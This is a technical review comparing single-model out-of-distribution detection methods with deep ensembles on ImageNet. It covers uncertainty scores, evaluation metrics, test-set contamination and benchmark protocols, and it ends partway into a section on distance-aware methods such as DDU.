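# Detecting out-of-distribution images on ImageNet: single-model methods compared with deep ensembles

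## The detection task, deep ensembles and the metrics

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs from outside the distribution of a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign one of their known classes to every image. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that then receives a picture of a bird, which it can only label "cat" or "dog". An OOD detector adds an uncertainty score to the label, so that a user can set aside images with high scores instead of relying on their labels.

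Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard classification task has 1,000 classes. Images from the same distribution as the training images are in-distribution (ID). An image can fall outside that distribution in two ways. Under novel-class shift, it shows something that belongs to none of the training classes, like the bird above. Under same-class shift, it belongs to a training class but looks different, for instance because it is blurry. Studies differ on which they count as OOD. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) counts only novel-class images.

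Deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of separately trained networks, are the usual standard for uncertainty scores. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much compute as one network, so many researchers have looked for single-model methods that detect OOD images equally well. Whether a method succeeds depends partly on the score and metric used.

### From logits to a detector

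An ImageNet classifier processes an image in stages. Most of its layers turn the pixels into a vector of features, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this research. A final layer converts the features into $K$ real numbers known as logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

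These probabilities always sum to 1, so the classifier has no way to express "none of these". They can also be high for meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class received a probability of 91% on average. Yet they also found that the top probability tends to be lower for OOD images than for ID images. It can therefore separate the two groups even where it misleads as a statement of confidence. Their baseline detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), here with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more suspicious image:

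$$U_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_k p_k$$

Entropy takes all $K$ probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes have the same probability. For 1,000 classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is about 6.9.

Both scores lose some information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so neither MSP nor entropy reflects the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that does. In its simplest form, the energy is

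$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 10, 5 and 5 for one image and 5, 0 and 0 for another. The top probability is 0.987 for both images, but the energies are about −10.01 and −5.01. The second image has the higher energy, so it counts as more likely to be OOD.

Liu and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For ID images the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. In their example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

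Any such score $U(x)$ becomes a detector once the user picks a threshold $t$. The detector accepts image $x$ as ID if $U(x) < t$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Users rarely know what OOD images they will meet, so Liu and colleagues use ID data to choose a $t$ at which the detector accepts a high fraction of ID images.

### Deep ensembles

Practitioners had long combined networks to raise accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using the same technique to estimate uncertainty. The main alternatives at the time were Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights and are harder to implement and slower to train.

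The recipe starts with $M$ copies of one architecture, each with different random weights. Each copy trains on the whole training set, in its own random order, with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. (An optional extra step trains the networks on slightly perturbed images as well.) At test time every member processes the image, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their softmax probabilities:

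$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

Random starting weights and shuffling provided enough variety. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training data, but it made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit Fort and colleagues (2020) with the standard explanation of why deep ensembles work. Networks with different seeds reach distinct solutions, whereas many approximations that need less compute explore only the area around one solution.

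Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles on ImageNet with the Inception architecture. A single network misclassified 22.2% of test images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement from ten, and the paper recommends five as the default. In an experiment closer to OOD detection, the team trained networks only on ImageNet's dog classes and tested them on both dogs and other classes. Uncertainty estimates for the unfamiliar classes improved as the ensemble grew, but the team presented this result as histograms, so it can't be compared with other methods' detection rates.

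An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times as much training compute, storage and compute per test image as one network. The members do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the total compute.

The comparison that did much to establish ensembles as the standard came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Its main concern was calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among predictions with 80% confidence, a well-calibrated classifier gets about 80% correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, with larger bins counting for more:

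$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s) \right|$$

Ovadia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They compared an ensemble of ten networks with several methods that need less compute. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which the user fits on held-out ID images. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at test time and averages the predictions from many passes through one network. The table gives the spread of ECE across the corrupted test sets; lower ECE is better.

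| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble in the easiest conditions, but the ensemble's lead was largest where calibration was generally worst. Size did not seem to explain this lead, since doubling the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks did not improve calibration under medium and strong shift. The team also found that an ensemble of about five members might be enough.

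However, this evidence is indirect for OOD detection on ImageNet. All of the shifted ImageNet images belonged to the training classes, and Ovadia and colleagues tested novel-class images on CIFAR-10 networks, using photographs of house numbers. They also excluded methods that model the density of the inputs and methods with a dedicated OOD component, because differences in assumptions would have made a fair comparison difficult. Ensembles did better than other ways of producing class probabilities, but the study did not compare them with specialised single-model detectors.

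Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, with some reservations. They note that the ensembles' advantage narrows once each member is properly calibrated, and that much of it comes with $M$ times the training compute, so they recommend comparing methods at matched compute where possible.

### Mutual information and two kinds of uncertainty

MSP, entropy and energy all work with one network. An ensemble makes a fourth score possible, because its members can disagree. Mutual information measures that disagreement as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

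$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives the entropy decomposition:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{ensemble entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The link to disagreement becomes clearer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take the divergence of each member from the ensemble and average over members. Since the members' probabilities average to $\bar{p}$, the result is

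$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p}) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + H(\bar{p}) = \text{MI}$$

Mutual information is therefore the members' average distance from their own consensus, and it can never be negative.

Ensemble entropy alone cannot distinguish members that are each uncertain from members that disagree, as an example with two members and two classes shows. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the ensemble entropy is 0.693, all of it from the members' own uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. If one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is still (0.5, 0.5) and the ensemble entropy is still 0.693, but the average member entropy is only 0.325 and the mutual information is the remaining 0.368.

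Researchers often interpret the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a photograph may be too blurry to settle which of two similar dog breeds it shows, however well the network is trained. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Xia and Bouganis found that on ImageNet-scale test sets, mutual information did worse on average as an OOD score than the entropy of a single network, even though this interpretation suggests it is the natural choice, since the training data constrain the members least on unfamiliar images.

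Gillis and Trappenberg describe the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the features. They also report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that mutual information can understate disagreement between members when each spreads its probability across the classes. If the two members above instead predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they still choose different classes, but mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.020.

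### AUROC, FPR@95 and AUPR

To evaluate a detector, researchers compute its scores on ID test images and OOD images and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID image, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

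Suppose four ID images have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD images have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They form 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image has the higher score in 14 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The two exceptions pair the ID image at 0.6 with the OOD images at 0.4 and 0.5.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at one threshold instead of all of them. The user sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. FPR@95 is then the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. With only four ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold must lie just above 0.6. The detector then also accepts two of the four OOD images, those at 0.4 and 0.5, which gives an FPR@95 of 50%.

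This definition treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector classifies as ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, uses this definition, as do Liu and colleagues and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *In or Out?* (2023), a study of ImageNet test sets, states the same rule without the ambiguous labels, fixing the share of ID inputs the detector accepts and then counting the OOD inputs it falsely accepts.

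Other researchers, including Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as the positive class instead. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images, and a false positive is an ID image flagged as OOD. In the example, catching all four OOD images requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags the ID image at 0.6. The false positive rate is now one in four, or 25%, for the same scores.

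Papers call both versions "FPR@95" or "FPR95". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that these are different metrics and that some papers never state which class is positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) reports that papers citing one another switch between the two, and adds a subscript to tell them apart. A stated convention can also mislead, as in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, which describes OOD as the positive class but measures FPR@95 where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. The safest check is to see which images set the threshold. From here on, FPR@95 means the version that accepts 95% of ID images.

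AUROC does not have this problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the positive image has the higher score in the same pairs of ID and OOD images.

The third metric, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positive images that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its positive calls that are correct. AUPR summarises precision across all levels of recall, and its value depends on which class is treated as positive. In the example, averaging the precision at each positive image gives about 0.89 with OOD as positive (AUPR-Out) and 0.92 with ID as positive (AUPR-In). *OpenOOD* (2022), a general OOD benchmark, reports AUPR-In.

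AUPR also depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images. If every ID image in the example appeared ten times, AUROC and FPR@95 would stay the same, but AUPR-Out would fall to about 0.63 because each false alarm would be counted ten times. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on handwritten digits, where ID images made up 20% of the total, one detector had an AUROC of 91%, an AUPR-In of 76% and an AUPR-Out of 98%.

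AUROC and FPR@95 can also rank two detectors differently, since FPR@95 depends heavily on the few ID images with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs of textures as OOD images. Energy improved FPR@95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

A detector with a high AUROC may still make many errors at a practical threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, again with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, at the single threshold that flags 5% of ID images. It missed 4.3% of OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, where its AUROC was 99.1%, and 50.9% of photographs of house numbers, where its AUROC was 89.9%. They argue that evaluations should keep one threshold across all OOD test sets, as a deployed system must, and should never tune it to the OOD images in the final test.

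### Detection, accuracy and calibration

Detection, accuracy under shift and calibration are separate properties, although ensembles often improve all three together. Accuracy and calibration both require a correct label, and a novel-class image has none among the classifier's options, so only detection applies to it.

Detection metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every top probability would turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.81 and could ruin calibration, but AUROC and FPR@95 would not change because the images would keep their order. A perfectly calibrated classifier can also fail at detection. Ovadia and colleagues observe that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by ignoring the image and always returning the overall class frequencies. With 1,000 equally common classes, it would be right 0.1% of the time, which matches its confidence, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because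 every image would get the same score.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same positive constant. This changes the model's confidences, and so its calibration, but leaves the predicted classes and accuracy the same because the largest logit stays the largest. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but that its calibration error rose significantly as corruption became stronger.

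Under same-class shift, the goals can even conflict. A network that is robust to blur will classify a blurry image of a dog correctly and may justifiably be as confident as it is about a sharp one. If a study counts blurry images as OOD, this robustness lowers the network's detection score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a detector must separate novel-class images from both clean and shifted images of the training classes. The shifted images count as ID, so flagging the blurry dog lowers the detector's score.

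## The test sets that stand in for shifted inputs

A deployed classifier may receive any kind of image, but researchers can test detectors only on images they have collected. Most ImageNet comparisons use the same few public test sets, each representing one kind of shift. The sets differ in image source, difficulty and how carefully people checked them, and these differences can change which detector performs best.

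### Same-class shift: ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs on which researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote algorithms for 15 types of corruption in four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital. For example, Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in low light, and a weather corruption might add fog to a picture of a dog. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided four extra types, and studies differ in how many they use. Ovadia and colleagues used 16, while *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, counts 19.

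*SwordBench* leaves out the highest severity, at which the damage often hides the object.

ImageNetV2 represents a subtler shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could to see whether classifiers would do equally well on new images. They collected photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk which ones showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it. The team assembled three test sets from one pool of photographs, each with 10,000 images, ten per class.

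| Version | How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | Highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The ImageNetV2 images are ordinary photographs with correct labels. Yet the accuracy of a ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% on the original images to 67.0% on MatchedFrequency, the version of ImageNetV2 closest to the original. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Another version, TopImages, was easier than the original, so a study that uses ImageNetV2 as shifted data needs to state which version it used.

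### Novel-class shift: five test sets

Two of the most common novel-class sets each have a narrow theme. Textures contains 5,640 photographs, each showing one of 47 patterns, such as stripes or bubbles. The iNaturalist set contains 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, taken from a website where people share observations of nature. A typical image shows a cactus or a fern. Huang and Li selected the species for *MOS* (2021), a paper on a detection method.

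Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *ViM* that a narrow test set is easy to "hack" because a method may happen to suit its theme. They ran nine detectors on one classifier, and the best detector's AUROC exceeded the average by 10.5 percentage points on Textures, 6.1 on iNaturalist and 5.6 on OpenImage-O, a more varied set that they built.

OpenImage-O contains 17,632 everyday photographs with no common theme, taken from the test set of Open Images, whose creators collected photographs from Flickr without using a list of classes or tags. For each candidate, labellers saw the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, along with similar images from each class, and decided whether the photograph belonged to any of them. At least two people judged each photograph, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all of their labellers judged to be OOD. A photograph of an ImageNet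 object could still be included if the object's class was not among the ten shown.

The other two sets come from the full ImageNet database, often called ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes including the standard 1,000. Each class is an entry in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used the tree to choose new classes by their similarity to the standard ones. For each candidate class, they added up the number of steps to each of the 1,000 standard classes. Classes with low totals went into SSB-hard, the hard half of their Semantic Shift Benchmark, and those with high totals went into SSB-easy. Each half has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images.

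ImageNet-O is a set of difficult images found with a trained network. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) removed the standard classes from the full ImageNet database and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. They kept the images that the network assigned to a standard class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 visually clear ones by hand. Some show a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the standard class "triceratops". Only 200 of the standard classes count as in-distribution in this test.

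Networks pre-trained on the full database may already have seen the classes in SSB-hard and ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing such networks on ImageNet-O, and Vaze and colleagues note that the vision transformer in their study had this advantage. (A vision transformer, or ViT, processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions.)

### The selection effect in ImageNet-O

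Hendrycks and colleagues chose images by confidence, measured as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so they kept only the images on which an MSP detector fails. On the resulting test set, ResNet-50 had an AUPR-Out of 16.2%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. This does not mean that ResNet-50 is useless for detecting new classes in general, since the test excludes the images it would have flagged.

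The selection can also distort comparisons. Some images may have been chosen because of quirks in the network that selected them, which gives other networks an advantage. This matters most if the selecting network is also the single-network baseline against an ensemble. However, the images also fooled networks that took no part in the selection. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUPR-Out of 18.0% for ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer, so many of the mistakes are common to different architectures.

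The selection also distorts comparisons between types of score, because it directly penalises softmax confidence but not scores that use the network's features. Residual, one such score, measures how far an image's features depart from the main directions of variation in the training features. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues with one classifier, Residual had an AUROC of 81.6% on ImageNet-O, compared with 57.1% for MSP, but on iNaturalist MSP had the higher AUROC, 87.9% compared with 76.8%. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because Residual also did much better than MSP on Textures, where nobody had filtered the images by confidence.

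### ImageNet objects in OOD test sets

All of these tests rely on the OOD images containing nothing from the training classes. *In or Out?*, by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, checks whether this holds. It counts an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and finds that test sets break this rule in two ways. Sometimes a whole category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other cases the category doesn't overlap, but a particular image includes an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

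The team inspected 400 random images from each test set and left out unclear cases. The table includes two more sets they examined, Places (photographs of scenes) and Species (photographs of organisms).

| Test set | Images | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 9,822 | 59.5% |
| Species | 700,000 | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 50,000 | 41.6% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| Textures without four overlapping categories | 5,160 | 20.0% |
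| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the best and worst sets. The high share in SSB-hard partly reflects gaps in WordNet. For example, WordNet places "police dog" neither above nor below any other dog class in its tree, but the images in that class mostly show German shepherds, a standard ImageNet class. Choosing classes by their position in the tree cannot prevent such overlaps.

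Contamination penalises good detectors because they recognise the familiar objects. *In or Out?* gives the example of a desert road photograph that also shows a pole, which belongs to an ImageNet class. A ViT recognised the pole confidently enough to accept the image as ID. This was correct, but it counted as an error because the test set labelled the image OOD. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, and its low-confidence prediction was scored as a correct detection. In another photograph, the ViT recognised oranges behind a flying fox, while the ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey with low confidence and was again scored as correct.

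A simple calculation shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose a perfect detector gives every truly OOD image a higher score than any ID image, and treats contaminated images exactly like other ID images. If a share $p$ of the supposed OOD images is contaminated, the detector wins all comparisons for the clean share and half of those for the contaminated share:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

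For SSB-hard, with $p = 0.416$, the perfect detector's AUROC is only 79.2%. A detector can exceed this only if it scores the contaminated images as more likely to be OOD than ordinary ID images. On Places, the perfect detector's FPR@95 would be about 57%, because it would accept 95% of the contaminated images.

The team also measured the effect of contamination on two ViT-based detectors, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's features with the average features of each training class. Removing contaminated images from the Species sample lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. Contamination had therefore inflated both false positive rates and changed the difference between them.

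As a replacement, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species, and others are dishes, household objects or scenes. They inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the software displayed a ViT's five most likely classes beside each image. They removed an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the OOD object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

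They also had to interpret the class names. The ImageNet class "orangutan" lists the scientific name of the Bornean species among its keywords, but the team excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the common name fits it too. They counted the northern elephant seal as OOD because it differs from the ImageNet class "sea lion" in several respects, such as having no external ears.

Carefully checked test sets still have limitations. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that NINCO and OpenImage-O mostly use images from outside the ImageNet database. Those images may differ from ImageNet images in appearance as well as content, and a detector could exploit this. Their own set, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images in 637 classes, selected from the full database after manual checks. But to avoid ambiguous biological categories, they removed every class that WordNet lists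 as an organism, so the set cannot show how well a detector recognises unfamiliar animals or plants.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

The ImageNet version of *OpenOOD v1.5* combines five of these test sets into a common protocol, so that researchers can compare detectors on the same images.

| Part | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
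| Near-OOD test | The other 45,000 | SSB-hard and NINCO |
| Far-OOD test | The same 45,000 | iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O |

The benchmark's version of SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 classes, slightly fewer than the original. ImageNet-O is not part of the protocol.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as how strongly to clip the features. In some earlier studies, researchers chose them using the test images, which makes results too optimistic. Under the OpenOOD protocol, researchers pick the settings with the best AUROC on the validation images and use them for all five test sets. But the OOD validation images share a source with one of the far-OOD sets, so the chosen settings may work better on that set than on the others.

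Near-OOD normally means that the new classes resemble the training classes. Because similarity was hard to judge with 1,000 varied training classes, the benchmark groups its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. This makes the grouping partly circular. SSB-hard counts as near-OOD because its AUROCs are low, but contamination may be one reason they are low.

The near-OOD result is the average of the AUROCs on SSB-hard and NINCO, so the two sets count equally despite their very different sizes. If about 42% of SSB-hard is contaminated and NINCO has no contamination, the perfect detector from the earlier calculation would have a near-OOD AUROC of about 89.6%. Contamination would then account for part of the gap between current detectors' scores and 100%.

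### Same-class shift in the full-spectrum setting

In the standard protocol, all ID test images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced the full-spectrum setting, which also counts shifted images of the known classes as ID. They argue that classifiers should generalise beyond their training images, and that a detector which rejects every unusual image of a known class works against this aim. In one of their benchmarks, a model learns to identify COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source, and X-rays from other hospitals or machines still count as ID.

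The ImageNet version in *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the same OOD images and adds three sets to the ID test images. These are 10,000 images sampled evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C, all of ImageNetV2, and ImageNet-R, which shows objects from 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings.

Other researchers label the same images as OOD. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag same-class shift because it can make a network unreliable, and tests them on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats corrupted images as OOD, while *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results in the full-spectrum setting.

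A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose two clean dog images score 0.1 and 0.2, and two images of an unknown animal score 0.4 and 0.8. Detector A is sensitive to blur and gives blurred copies of the dog images scores of 0.6 and 0.7. Detector B ignores blur, so the copies still score 0.1 and 0.2.

| Images to flag | Images to accept | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|
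| Blurred dogs | Clean dogs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Unknown animals | Clean dogs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unknown animals | Clean and blurred dogs (full-spectrum) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Detectors A and B perform equally well on the standard novel-class test. If a study counts blurred images as OOD, A is perfect and B is no better than guessing. In the full-spectrum setting, A does worse than B because it ranks the unknown animal with a score of 0.4 below both blurred dogs.

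Many real detectors behave like A. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* fell by more than 10 percentage points in the full-spectrum setting. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also found that, when they compared images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD at similar visual distances from ImageNet, recent detectors responded more strongly to familiar objects in a new style than to new objects. Two detectors, ViM and ReAct, even scored a photograph of an ostrich as considerably more out-of-distribution after it was zoomed in, although the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

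A detector that accepts all same-class images meets the full-spectrum definition, but it also accepts many images that the classifier mislabels. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 76.2% of the ID images correctly in the standard OpenOOD test but only 54.4% in the full-spectrum test. A fifth of the ImageNet-C sample has the highest corruption severity, at which the object may no longer be visible.

Some researchers avoid this conflict by defining the task as failure detection, in which a detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest. A blurred photo of a dog then counts as ID for a classifier that recognises the dog and as OOD for one that does not. According to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, studies that used this definition consistently found that no modern detector did better than MSP. The definition suits users who need reliable labels, but someone looking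 for new classes to add to a classifier would want a detector that ignores blur and flags only unfamiliar objects.

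## Deep Deterministic Uncertainty: a single network reported equal to an ensemble

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, so an image unlike anything in the training set can receive a confident label if it lies far from every boundary. Distance-aware methods, such as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), use a single network to measure how far the image lies from the training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) reported in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that DDU performs as well as deep ensembles on several OOD tests, including one for ImageNet.

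An ensemble can still be confident far from the training data, because all its members may make the same mistake. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two crescent-shaped classes. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the crescents, while the paper's distance-based method was confident only near the training points. The paper attributes the ensemble's failure to a lack of diversity among its members, which may be less of a problem on harder tasks such as ImageNet.

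### Feature collapse

Moving a camera slightly can change almost every pixel while barely changing what the image shows, so distance-aware methods compare features instead of pixels. This works only if OOD images get different features from ID images, which ordinary training does not ensure. A network may give an OOD image nearly the same features as ID images, a failure called feature collapse. No score computed from those features can then detect that the image is OOD.

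Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain how training can cause this. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A network can discard $x_2$ and still classify these inputs as well as possible. The input (1, 1000) then gets the same features as (1, 0), although no training example had an $x_2$ near 1,000. A user would want to know about such a value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but discarding it is right if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. Keeping more information helps detection but can make classification harder.

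The usual remedy is to require that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. Let $h(x)$ be the features of input $x$, and $d$ a distance between inputs. The bi-Lipschitz condition requires two constants, $0 < L_1 < L_2$, such that for every pair of inputs

$$L_1 \, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \, d(x, x')$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper bound stops small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features, which would harm generalisation.

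Residual connections help with the lower bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so it computes $x + g(x)$. Differences between two inputs survive the block unless $g$ cancels them. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel them completely:

$$(1-\alpha) \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x')) \rVert \le (1+\alpha) \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

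For a stack of $B$ such blocks, the bounds become $(1-\alpha)^B$ and $(1+\alpha)^B$.

Spectral normalisation is meant to keep $\alpha$ small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. At every training step, the algorithm computes an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of this norm and, if $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\lambda$.

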